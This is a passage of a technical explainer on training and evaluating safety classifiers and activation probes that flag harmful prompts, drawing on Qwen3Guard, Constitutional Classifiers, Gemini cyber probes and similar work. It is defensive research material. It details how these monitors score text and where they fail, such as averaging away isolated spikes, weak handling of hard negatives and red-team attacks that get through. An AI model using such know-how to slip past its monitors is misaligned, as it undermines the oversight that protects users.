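A guard can learn any feature that predicts the labels in its training data, including features unrelated to harm. The naive Bayes classifier is a simple example because it uses only word counts. For each word in a prompt, it adds to the prompt's score the logarithm of how many times more common that word is among unsafe training prompts than among safe ones.

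Suppose the training data has 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe prompts. "Make" appears in 300 of the unsafe prompts and 30 of the safe ones, a ratio of 10, so it adds 2.3 to the log-odds that any prompt containing it is unsafe, including a question about how to make a cake. "Bomb" appears in 100 unsafe prompts and 2 safe ones, a ratio of 50, so it adds 3.9.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an attempt to prevent this by generating pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with a similar surface structure, such as "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb". In the example, a builder could replace 270 ordinary safe prompts with counterparts about making cakes, kites and shelves. "Make" would then appear in 300 prompts of each class and add nothing to the score. An unsafe prompt that scores 1.5 because of other words would now rank above the cake question instead of below it. This changes the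 order of the prompts, so it improves separation and isn't just a shift.

The pairs don't reduce the effect of "bomb", which still adds 3.9. If anything, they strengthen it, since "bomb" distinguishes the unsafe prompt from its partner. Removing that effect takes hard negatives, which are safe prompts that contain the alarming word, such as "Who designed the first atomic bomb?" or "What does a bomb disposal robot do?" When 98 of these replace other safe prompts, "bomb" is equally common in both classes, and only its combination with the rest of the sentence predicts the label, which a language model can learn but a word counter can't.

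The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues tested needed both kinds of training examples. Pairs of prompts that differ only in the object should reduce false alarms on questions like "How to make a bread", and safe prompts with alarming words should reduce errors on XSTest.

Another technique in the same Qwen pipeline could weaken the effect of the pairs. The developers told a language model to include terms such as "TNT", "C4" and "black powder" to get varied prompts about explosives. If nearly all the resulting prompts are unsafe, the classifier can learn to treat each keyword as a sign of an unsafe prompt. A builder can catch this early by counting how often each keyword appears in the safe and unsafe examples.

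### Hard negatives in Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Hard negatives matter a lot for these probes, because people who defend computer systems make many of the same requests as people who attack them.

The team used two sets of hard negatives. Cybersecurity experts curated and labeled the first, a set of short prompts that includes questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, requests to review code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on training platforms. The second contains synthetic multi-turn conversations that resemble attacks in which the user's intent emerges gradually, but these conversations never turn malicious. Without them, a probe trained on gradual attacks might treat any long conversation about security as an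 attack.

The team trained all the probes on examples of both kinds. The table compares two of them with two Gemini models that had only a written instruction to detect attacks. The "selected" probe is the one the team chose for further experiments.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
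| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, but the probe flagged less than half as many of the short hard negatives. Training on hard negatives may explain this, but so could differences in the two classifiers' inputs and in how they compute a score. The comparison includes no probe trained without hard negatives, so it can't separate these explanations. The multi-turn result is less certain because the set apparently has only 61 conversations, since every rate in that column is a multiple of 1/61. The probe flagged 7 of them and Flash flagged 12.

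Even after this training, the selected probe flagged short hard negatives about ten times as often as ordinary prompts. This is partly because Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold using validation data that had only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so hard negatives had no influence on it. In each classifier's overall test error, they weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a hard negative, because they considered occasional mistakes on hard negatives acceptable. A company that sells tools to security professionals would probably choose different weights, because hard negatives are its ordinary traffic.

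### Generate examples from a written policy

Experts can't write hard negatives for every subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to generate them from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. Anthropic, where the team works, uses its classifiers to protect the Claude models.

In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemical agents. The permitted list has three groups:

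- harmless chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and school laboratory work
- harmful requests outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID
- everyday topics, such as workout plans and movie reviews

Fake IDs count as permitted because the classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons. Some of the everyday entries repeat the forbidden list's vocabulary of weapons production ("purification", "scaling up", "release systems") in innocent settings, so they can serve as hard negatives. They include purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program.

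A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category on both lists and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples, change the system prompt, or wrap the examples in known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). Safe prompts need these transformations as much as unsafe ones do. If only the unsafe prompts were in French or in a strange format, a guard could learn to treat the language or format itself as a sign of harm.

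To test the permitted list, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from it. Both versions also had a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Adding the examples improved robustness, the classifiers' ability to catch attacks, by over 40%. Safe examples help because the team calibrates the threshold on harmless queries to limit false positives. When the classifier gives those queries lower scores, it separates them better from attacks, so the team can lower the threshold and catch more attacks.

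Leaving out any one of the three permitted groups clearly made the classifiers worse. No single group mattered most for both the prompt classifier and the one that checks the model's answers. More training data also helped substantially, and using more kinds of transformation generally helped. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false positives further by finding harmless topics that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining the classifier.

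An early prototype of the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version for the same policy had a false positive rate of about 1.7% and let fewer recorded attacks through. Raising the threshold alone could not have reduced both false positives and missed attacks. However, the team had changed several things at once, including the permitted list, the thresholds and the number of transformations. The recorded attacks also came from people trying to beat the prototype, so attacks aimed at the new version might succeed more often.

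The chemical-weapons classifiers still wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, an expert-level test, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broad and much less technical academic test. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited ability in advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. The training data may also have contributed, because most of the permitted chemistry topics are from school, industry or everyday life.

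### How close hard negatives should come to the boundary

Some of Sharma and colleagues' advice seems to contradict the case for hard negatives. They recommend checking that safe training prompts are not close to the classification boundary. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, they left out an automatically generated set of "benign" prompts because its similarity to the forbidden categories made the data noisier.

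The contradiction disappears if we distinguish prompts that are worded like forbidden requests from prompts that are close to forbidden under the policy. "What is sarin gas?" and "Are chemical weapons banned under international law?" use the vocabulary of forbidden requests, but the policy clearly allows both. The team trained other classifiers on questions like these, adding nearly as many of them as generated attacks. By contrast, a detailed question about handling a restricted chemical might be allowed or forbidden, so labeling it "safe" is a guess. If a third of such guesses are wrong, a classifier that fits the labels will score the whole group as safe and let that third through.

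A good hard negative contains words that are common in harmful prompts, but several people who read the policy would all call it safe. If they would disagree, the label is uncertain and the prompt needs different treatment.

Generated attacks need a similar check, because rewriting a request can change its meaning. Sharma and colleagues found that many attacks from their automated system no longer led to an answer to the original harmful question, and that training on them made the classifiers worse. Keeping every attack that produced something harmful still led to too many refusals, so they kept only attacks whose answers overlapped sufficiently with an unrestricted model's answer to the original question. Kramár and colleagues had the same concern about test prompts that hide an attack in a story, and used a model to confirm that the answers were harmful.

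### Cover the sources that real prompts come from

Synthetic examples can resemble each other more than they resemble real traffic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the difference for a probe built at Reflection AI. They divided conversations with AI agents into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. One training set had 325,469 chunks from the team's synthetic attack campaign. The other had 316,228 chunks from that campaign, deployment and outside vendors.

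The team scored both probes with a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mixed training set raised the score from 0.698 to 0.836 on deployment and vendor conversations, but lowered it slightly on synthetic ones, from 0.937 to 0.930. Since the mixed set was a little smaller, the gain must come from the kind of data and not the amount.

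Another difference between training and real use mattered less. In part of the synthetic data, a language model made up the results of the agent's commands instead of running them. A probe trained on those conversations scored 0.892 on conversations with real command results, compared with 0.903 for a probe trained on real results. Simulation is cheaper, so a builder could reasonably spend the savings on more varied user requests.

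More training data also improved detection. The full mixed training set had about a million labeled chunks, and detection was still improving at that size, with no clear plateau.

### Train on missed attacks, but not on them alone

Training a guard on the attacks it missed can go wrong, as Zenity Labs' *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers* shows. Zenity Labs ran Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for prompt injections, on a dataset made up entirely of attacks and sorted them into those the classifier caught and those it missed. They then trained the classifier to make its internal activations for the missed attacks more like its activations for the caught ones.

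The original classifier caught only about 30% of 208,095 real attacks. After training, it caught 99.2% of attacks of the same kind. It also had the highest AUROC of the models compared across other datasets. But it began to give harmless inputs extremely high scores, and at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier from ProtectAI did better.

Calibration alone can't explain this result, which Zenity Labs describes as a collapse in calibration. If every score had simply risen, a higher threshold would have restored the old false positive rate without missing more attacks. The fine-tuned classifier did worse than another classifier with a lower AUROC, so it must have ranked some harmless inputs above many of the attacks. A problem confined to the top 0.1% of safe prompts hardly affects AUROC. The comparison is with a different classifier, so it doesn't show whether Prompt Guard 2 itself became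 worse at that false positive rate.

A likely cause is that the method sorted and trained on attacks alone. As described, it did nothing to stop harmless text from moving towards the caught attacks too. The natural remedy is to pair every batch of missed attacks with safe prompts in the same format and on the same subjects.

### Class proportions mainly shift the boundary

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes raising the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples from 1:1 to 2:1. The model became more permissive, and its labels for some borderline test prompts changed from unsafe to safe.

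Bayes' rule predicts this. A guard that fits its training data perfectly gives prompt x the log-odds

$$d(x) = \log L(x) + \log\frac{n_{\text{unsafe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}}$$

where L(x) is the likelihood ratio and the two n's are the numbers of unsafe and safe training examples. Doubling the safe examples subtracts log 2, or 0.69, from every prompt's log-odds. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.90, and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5, the only verdicts that change are those for prompts that used to score between 0.50 and 0.67. The prompts stay in the same order, so raising the threshold to 0.67 would have had exactly the same effect without retraining.

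Real guards follow this formula only roughly, and it applies only when the extra safe examples are of the same kinds as before. If a builder doubles the safe examples by adding hard negatives on subjects the data lacked, L(x) changes, and the classes may separate. Adding safe data can therefore change L(x) or leave it as it was, and comparing the guard before and after at a fixed false positive rate will show which happened.

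Weighting examples differently during training has the same effect as changing their number. Alfano and colleagues' training data has about 3.5 harmless chunks for every harmful one, but they gave the two classes equal total weight. By the formula, this weighting adds about 1.2 to every chunk's log-odds.

A guard trained on balanced data also overstates the risk of real prompts, most of which are safe. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmful and half harmless, which is a sensible way to give a classifier enough examples of each. But if only one real prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, the log-odds would be too high by log 999, or 6.9, and a score of 0.998 would correspond to a true probability of about 33%. Subtracting 6.9 from all the log-odds would correct the probabilities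 without changing the ranking.

### Label parts of a conversation separately

A single label for a whole conversation is wrong for many of its parts. If a user asks for malware and the assistant refuses, only the request is harmful. Alfano and colleagues therefore had a language model divide each conversation into chunks and label each chunk, taking into account what came before it.

They trained the same type of probe on chunk labels and on labels that each covered a whole conversation, using three learning rates. At picking out harmful requests, measured by AUROC limited to low false positive rates, probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.89 to 0.90, and probes trained on conversation labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. Conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.95 to 0.96 compared with 0.94 to 0.95. Chunk labels therefore suit a guard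 that has to block a particular message, while conversation labels may be enough for one that selects whole conversations for review.

With either kind of label, models now do much of the labeling, and their mistakes end up in the training data. For Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models voted on each unlabeled example, and their combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a set labeled by people. If half of that set is unsafe, an F1 of 0.9 would mean about one label in ten was wrong.

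### Three treatments for uncertain labels

Even with careful labeling, some prompts could be judged either safe or unsafe. A builder can give them a separate label, leave them unlabeled, or record the uncertainty as a number.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the developers produced the guard's "controversial" label. They split the training data into two halves. On the first half, they trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe examples, then had both label the second half. They then swapped the halves and repeated this. They labeled an example "controversial" when the stricter and looser models disagreed about it. The split keeps the models from labeling their own training examples, where they might repeat memorized labels. The report is inconsistent about which mixture produced the stricter model, but the procedure only requires the two models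 to differ.

The formula for class proportions shows which examples this selects. Suppose one model is trained on twice as many safe as unsafe examples, and the other on the reverse. Their log-odds for the same prompt then differ by log 4, or 1.4. They disagree at a threshold of 0.5 only if a model trained on balanced data would give the prompt a score between 0.33 and 0.67. A "controversial" prompt is therefore one that these models score near the boundary. People may disagree about such a prompt, but the models may also just be bad at classifying it. Finally, the developers used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labeling errors.

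The third label lets the operator choose between two boundaries without retraining, but all the prompts between those boundaries share that label, so the training data doesn't show which of them are more harmful.

Alfano and colleagues leave a chunk unlabeled when its label is uncertain. Their judge, a language model, works through a fixed set of questions about the policy, and each answer determines the next question. If an answer is unclear, the judge moves to a more specific question or follows both possible paths. Suppose it's unclear whether a user owns the server they want to scan. If both paths end in "harmless", the chunk gets that label. If one ends in "harmful", the chunk stays in the conversation as context but gets no label, so it has no direct effect on training.

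In the test data, only 99 of 117,290 chunks (less than 0.1%) ended up this way. Of those, 80 were user requests from deployment, where people presumably state their purposes less clearly than in synthetic conversations. The low total doesn't prove that the other labels are right. When the team looked at chunks that the probe had flagged but the judge had labeled harmless, in conversations that also contained harm, many appeared to be harmful. The procedure can only set aside chunks that the judge identifies as uncertain, so chunks that it confidently mislabels keep their wrong labels.

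The remaining option is to train on soft labels. If a share c of the raters call a prompt unsafe and the guard gives it a score s, the usual training loss is

$$\ell(s, c) = -c\,\log s - (1-c)\,\log(1-s)$$

which is smallest when s equals c. A prompt that 60% of raters call unsafe thus has a target of 0.6. A majority vote would set its target to 1, the same as for a request that everyone calls unsafe.

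Rounding labels to the majority can greatly reduce recall. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the middle group had η = 0.4, so majority labels would mark all of it "safe", like the 800 everyday prompts. In the worst case, the guard learns to give both groups the same score. An operator who accepts a false positive rate of 7.6% would then catch about 69% of the unsafe prompts, because after flagging the top group, the guard could only pick from the rest at random. With soft labels equal to η, the guard could rank the middle group above the everyday one and catch 94% at the same false positive rate.

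Soft labels don't necessarily require a large panel for every prompt. If many similar prompts each have one vote from a randomly chosen rater, a guard that fits them all will learn the average, which is again 0.6. Replacing the votes with their majority loses that average. But a guard trained on votes will also learn the raters' misjudgments about how many senders mean harm.

### Keep uncertain prompts in the test set

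Removing uncertain prompts from the training data can be reasonable, but also removing them from the test data makes a guard look better than it is, because users will still send prompts like these.

Suppose a team tests the ideal classifier on the same 1,000 prompts but first removes the 100 in the middle group as too ambiguous to label. Of the remaining 900 prompts, 103 are unsafe and 797 are safe. The classifier flags the top group, which gives a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 0.6%. On all 1,000 prompts, recall is only 66% if the threshold is above the middle group, and 94% if it is below, but the lower threshold raises the false positive rate to 7.6%. The test without the middle group gives the same result for both thresholds, so the operator can't use it to choose between them.

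Alfano and colleagues exclude unlabeled chunks from evaluation as well as training. This can barely have changed their overall results, because they excluded fewer than one chunk in 1,000. If a team discards a tenth of its prompts, the distortion could be as large as in the example.

Hard cases can also distort a test in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues included OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that seem harmful, in their test data, and point out that false positive rates on it should be much higher than on typical traffic. Prompts with uncertain labels therefore belong in the test at their real share of traffic, or in a separate set with its own results. When nobody can settle the labels, a builder can still report how many of these prompts the guard flags at each threshold, so the operator can see how many users the choice of threshold will affect.

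## Choose the model, the loss and the combination of classifiers

Training a larger model on the same data has only slightly improved how well Qwen3Guard separates safe from unsafe English prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average F1 of 88.1 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 89.3 for 4 billion and 90.0 for 8 billion, a gain of 1.9 points for a model 13 times the size. Each average covers seven benchmarks and uses the better of the model's two modes on each.

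### What limits the gain from size

Wrong labels in the tests could produce such a plateau. Suppose half of a test set is labelled unsafe and a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong. A guard that judged every prompt correctly would disagree with a tenth of the labels, and its F1 would be 90. If the errors fall at random, though, a guard whose true accuracy rises by 10 points still gains 8 points of accuracy on this test. Wrong labels can therefore explain a nearly flat curve only if the smallest guard already scores close to the maximum they allow.

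The training labels may also matter. All three sizes learned from the same labels, most of them produced by other models, and a large guard can learn a labelling mistake as easily as a small one. When the developers used a bigger model to correct some of these labels, the 4-billion-parameter guard's average score rose by 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 in loose mode. Doubling the guard's size raised the average by 0.7 points, but this figure is uncertain because the developers give two WildGuardTest scores for the 4-billion-parameter guard, 85.6 and 88.4. With the higher score, its average would be 89.7, and doubling its size would add only 0.3 points.

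The choice of tests may also explain why larger guards gain so little. The smallest guard already scores about 99 on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Without those two sets, the total gain is 2.3 points instead of 1.9. English may also be too easy a language to show the benefit of size. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 40 languages, the average F1 rose from 74.8 for the smallest guard to 81.6 for the middle one and 85.0 for the largest. From the smallest guard to the largest, the English score rose by only 1.9 points, while the average for the 30 least prominent languages rose by 11.7.

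An average F1 can also hide progress on hard negatives. Lek and colleagues ran all three sizes in strict mode on harmless prompts with alarming cues, and the guards flagged 32%, 24% and 20% of them. A more permissive threshold could cause such a drop, but the guards' ranking of prompts also improved, with AUPRC on XSTest rising from 95.3% to 98.0% and then 98.7%.

So the small gain is weak evidence that the labels limit performance. A more direct check is to train guards of two sizes and have people relabel a sample of the prompts that both get wrong. If people mostly agree with the guards, the labels are limiting performance. If they mostly agree with the original labels, the guards share a weakness that a bigger model or better data might still remove.

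Tests that resemble the training data can make a large model look less useful than it is. Cunningham and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large Claude model to classify prompts. On held-out prompts, including unfamiliar attacks, it did about as well as a fully trained model that took a quarter as much compute to run. But on data like the training set, its loss was much higher than that of fully trained models with similar held-out results. The researchers think the larger base model generalized better. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement.

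### Train a probe when only the whole exchange has a label

The protected model is usually much larger than any guard, and a probe can use its activations with almost no extra computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Sharma and colleagues describe a probe that judges the user's prompt and the model's answer together while the model is still writing. At each token, the probe computes log-odds z as a learned weighted sum of the activations from every layer. They estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

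Training the probe is difficult because each exchange has only one label, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. For example, two exchanges may open with the same harmless chemistry question. One is labelled 1 because the user goes on to extract instructions for a weapon, and the other is labelled 0 because it stays harmless. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, pushes the score during the shared opening towards 0.5, the average of the two labels. That score is correct as a forecast of how the exchange will end, but the operator needs a score for the text so far. Training therefore moves a harmless question into the range where the scores of safe and unsafe prompts overlap.

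Sharma and colleagues make two changes. They first average the log-odds over the latest 16 tokens. They then weight the loss at each position by how high its averaged log-odds are:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(\sigma(\bar z_t),\,y\big)$$

Here y is the label of the exchange, σ turns log-odds into a probability and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The temperature τ, set to 1, controls how much more weight the highest-scoring positions get. A very large τ would give every position the same weight.

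Suppose, for example, that the averaged log-odds at three positions in a harmful exchange are −4, −3 and 3, and only the last position contains anything harmful. With equal weights the loss is 2.4, nearly all of it from the first two positions, so training would raise the scores of the harmless opening. With the new weights, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight and the loss is 0.06, so the opening can keep its low scores.

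If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the loss would be 1.0 with equal weights and 3.0 with the new weights. The higher loss suits a system in which one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. Weighting positions by confidence in either label, "harmful" or "harmless", would not work, because it would penalize a confident "harmless" prediction early in an exchange that later turns harmful.

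Averaging protects against isolated spikes. If one token has log-odds of 12 and the 15 before it each have −3, the average is about −2, well below any sensible threshold. When the classifier is in use, the team replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The most attacks succeeded against the probe trained with neither change. Each change helped by itself, and the combination worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. Using the highest score so far as the prediction did worse, perhaps because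 each training step then corrects only one position.

The finished probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the exchange as text. It was still weak on hard negatives, flagging more harmless scientific requests than Haiku did.

### Which layers to read

A probe that used all the layers let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and every probe that used fewer did worse. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) also found that several layers work better than one, but its method worked best with a subset of them. The method classifies only prompts. For each layer, it measures how far the activations at the prompt's last token are from the average for safe prompts and the average for unsafe ones, and converts the two distances into a probability. It then learns one weight per layer, with a penalty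 that sets many of the weights to zero.

The two results come from different tasks and methods. The Anthropic probe learns a separate weight for every activation, so it can ignore the useless parts of a layer, while the other method can only keep or drop a layer's whole prediction. The useful layers also vary between models. They were mostly in the middle of Mistral and at the end of OLMo 2, two open language models, so a builder should choose them on validation data rather than copy them from another model.

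The way the method measured distance mattered more than the number of layers. Suppose one activation differs by 1 between the average safe and unsafe prompts and has a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class, while another differs by 2 and has a standard deviation of 4. The first separates the classes by 4 standard deviations and the second by half of one, yet ordinary distance gives the second more weight. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by accounting for how much each activation varies and how activations vary together. With Llama 3.1 8B, switching to it raised the average F1 from 77.2 to 86.3 using the last layer alone. Adding other layers raised it to 88.3.

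### Average classifiers that make different mistakes

Two classifiers can separate prompts better together than either does alone, provided they don't make the same mistakes. The bell-curve model shows by how much. Let both classifiers have safe and unsafe means D standard deviations apart, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores among prompts of the same class. Averaging the two scores leaves the distance between the means at D. The variance within each class changes from 1 to

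$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2\rho}{4} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

so the means are now D√(2/(1+ρ)) standard deviations apart. The table starts from two classifiers with D = 3.

| Correlation (ρ) | Distance after averaging | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 3.00 | 75% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 3.16 | 80% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 87% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 3.87 | 94% | 78% |
| 0 | 4.24 | 97% | 88% |

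A somewhat weaker second classifier can be a better choice than an equally strong one if its errors differ more from those of the first. Pairing the first classifier with one that has D = 2.5 and a correlation of 0.3 gives a combined distance of 3.41 and a recall of 86% at a 1% false positive rate. Pairing it with an equally strong classifier at a correlation of 0.8 gives a recall of 80%. But if the weaker classifier had D = 1.5, the combined distance would fall to 2.79, below that of the first classifier alone.

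Adding more classifiers has a limit too. The average of n of them has a variance of ρ + (1−ρ)/n, which never falls below ρ. Some of the spread they share comes from the prompts. If every classifier gives the lock question a middling score, their average will be middling too. The average also depends only on the prompt, so its error can't fall below the Bayes error, however many classifiers contribute.

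Sharma and colleagues found the pattern this calculation predicts. When they took a weighted average of the log-odds from their probe and the Haiku classifier, far fewer attacks succeeded than against either alone. Pairing the Haiku classifier with another text classifier a third of its size helped only modestly. They chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

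The researchers also compared how each classifier ranked the attacks. The probe's ranking correlated less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than the two text classifiers' rankings did with each other. Noise in one classifier is an unlikely explanation, since the probe was almost as good as the classifier it was combined with, and the combination beat both. These results all concern whole exchanges. In Anthropic's deployed system, the text classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious.

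Cunningham and colleagues saw a related effect for prompts alone, without averaging. A classifier that needed little compute dismissed the prompts it scored as clearly safe and passed the rest to their strongest classifier. At some settings, the pair did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. They attribute this to the two making different errors, so that the weaker one removed more of the stronger one's false alarms than of its correct detections.

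### Give the probe a memory

Alfano and colleagues' probe at Reflection AI reads the activations from one layer of Beam, the company's language model, and compresses the 5,120 numbers at each token to 64. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers as the conversation goes on. The memory lets earlier messages affect the score, which matters because an order to overwrite a database can be routine maintenance or sabotage depending on what came before. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. Alfano and colleagues used the softmax-weighted loss from Constitutional Classifiers++, but applied it within each labelled chunk of a conversation.

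With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text monitor, detected 72.7%. These detection rates overstate how much better the probe separates harmful chunks from harmless ones, because it also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% compared with 7.2%). Most of the probe's false alarms came from conversations that also contained harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in those conversations, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones.

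A fairer comparison uses AUROC calculated only over false positive rates up to 10%. The last column comes from a separate test on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity prompts, with each prompt judged alone.

| Monitor | All chunks | User requests in conversations | Whole conversations | Isolated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with memory | 0.884 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.867 |
| Probe without memory | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.939 | 0.866 |
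| Kimi K3 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.910 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.886 | 0.893 |

The probe's advantage over the text monitors is largest when it has to find the harmful part of a long conversation. The memory accounts for much of this lead, but it makes little difference to whether a whole conversation gets flagged and none to isolated prompts, where the text monitors were slightly ahead. Someone building a filter for single prompts therefore can't expect the 20-point lead in the headline figures.

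Some of the probe's lead over the text monitors within conversations may also come from the labels. The same language-model procedure labelled the training and test data, so the probe could learn that procedure's tendencies, including its mistakes. The text monitors were given the policy but were not trained on the labels. A text classifier trained on the same million chunks would be a stronger baseline.

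The memory only helps when there is a lot of labelled data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the probes with and without it performed about equally well, and the probe with memory did better as the team added more. Other kinds of memory worked almost as well as the one the team chose. One exception was a weighted average of everything so far, which scored 0.786 on chunks, below the probe with no memory. Harmful text probably stays in the average and keeps raising the scores of harmless text that follows.

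### Ask which label explains the text better

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues introduced in September 2026, estimates how probable a text would be under each label instead of predicting the label from the text. Its score is

$$\log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio L(x), the best possible score according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. LLaDA-Guard only estimates the two probabilities, so it doesn't inherit that guarantee. A perfect label predictor would also rank prompts in the same order as L. Any advantage must come from what the model learns in training.

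LLaDA-Guard builds on a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. To score a prompt of 20 tokens, it hides 3 of them and predicts them twice, once with the label "unsafe" beside the text and once with "safe". Suppose the log-probabilities of the three hidden tokens add up to −3.5 with "unsafe" and −3.8 with "safe". Scaling the difference of 0.3 from 3 tokens to 20 gives log-odds of 2, or a score of 0.88. The guard averages the results over three random selections of tokens, which takes six passes through the model.

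LLaDA-Guard should produce less overlap between safe and unsafe prompts because it learns from every token in the prompt, whereas a label predictor can get most training examples right by reacting to one alarming phrase. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of harmless test prompts with alarming cues, compared with 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 23% for WildGuard. But Llama Guard 3, an ordinary label predictor, flagged only 5%, and LLaDA-Guard's overall AUPRC was 1.4 points below Qwen3Guard's.

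Lek and colleagues isolated the scoring method better by also asking the trained LLaDA-Guard to predict the label directly. On three sets of prompts, scoring by explanation beat direct prediction by 0.2 to 1.9 points of F1 and 1.0 to 4.1 points of AUPRC. On two sets of responses, judged together with their prompts, it won by 7.7 and 8.8 points of F1. Training had optimized the explanation score, not direct prediction, so a model trained for direct prediction might close some of the gap. For a guard that sees only prompts, the benefit of scoring by explanation looks modest.

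### Compare a safe reading with an unsafe one

A guard can also compare two interpretations of the same prompt. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced ARBITER, which writes out the most plausible harmless reading, then the most plausible harmful one, and then chooses between them. It is slow, taking more than nine seconds per prompt on one GPU.

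In October 2026 the same team presented a faster version, LR-Guard, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. It adds 32 learned tokens to the end of the prompt: 8 for the safe reading, 8 for the unsafe one and 16 for the comparison. Training brings the model's activations at these tokens close to those ARBITER produces while writing the corresponding text. LR-Guard can then reach a verdict in 0.07 seconds without writing that text.

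LR-Guard's speed comes with little loss of accuracy. On the test prompts that matched each version's training data, its F1 was 88.0 on Aegis 2.0, 88.9 on WildGuardMix and 83.7 on ToxicChat, compared with 87.2, 89.1 and 82.3 for ARBITER. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which are hard negatives, LR-Guard had 10 false positives (4.0%) and ARBITER had 12 (4.8%). On its 200 unsafe prompts, LR-Guard missed 9 and ARBITER missed 6. LR-Guard therefore made 19 errors in total and ARBITER made 18, which is no sign of better separation.

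All these results concern prompts, and Islam and colleagues don't report recall at a strict false positive rate. This omission matters because Chegini and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before the verdict sharply reduced recall at a 1% false positive rate. Whether silent reasoning avoids this problem has not yet been tested.

Changing the training data affected LR-Guard far more than replacing written reasoning with silent reasoning. The team trained three versions of the same design and tested each on the safe and unsafe prompts in Aegis 2.0.

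| Training data | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.5% | 9.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 40.1% | 6.0% |
| ToxicChat | 12.4% | 27.8% |

Much of this difference is a shift in the boundary, which a new threshold could correct. But the separation between safe and unsafe prompts also differs. In the bell-curve model, these rates correspond to means 2.3 standard deviations apart for the version trained on Aegis 2.0, and 1.8 and 1.7 for the other two. A builder whose training labels follow a different policy from the product's should fix that mismatch before comparing architectures.

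## Give the classifier more information than the prompt

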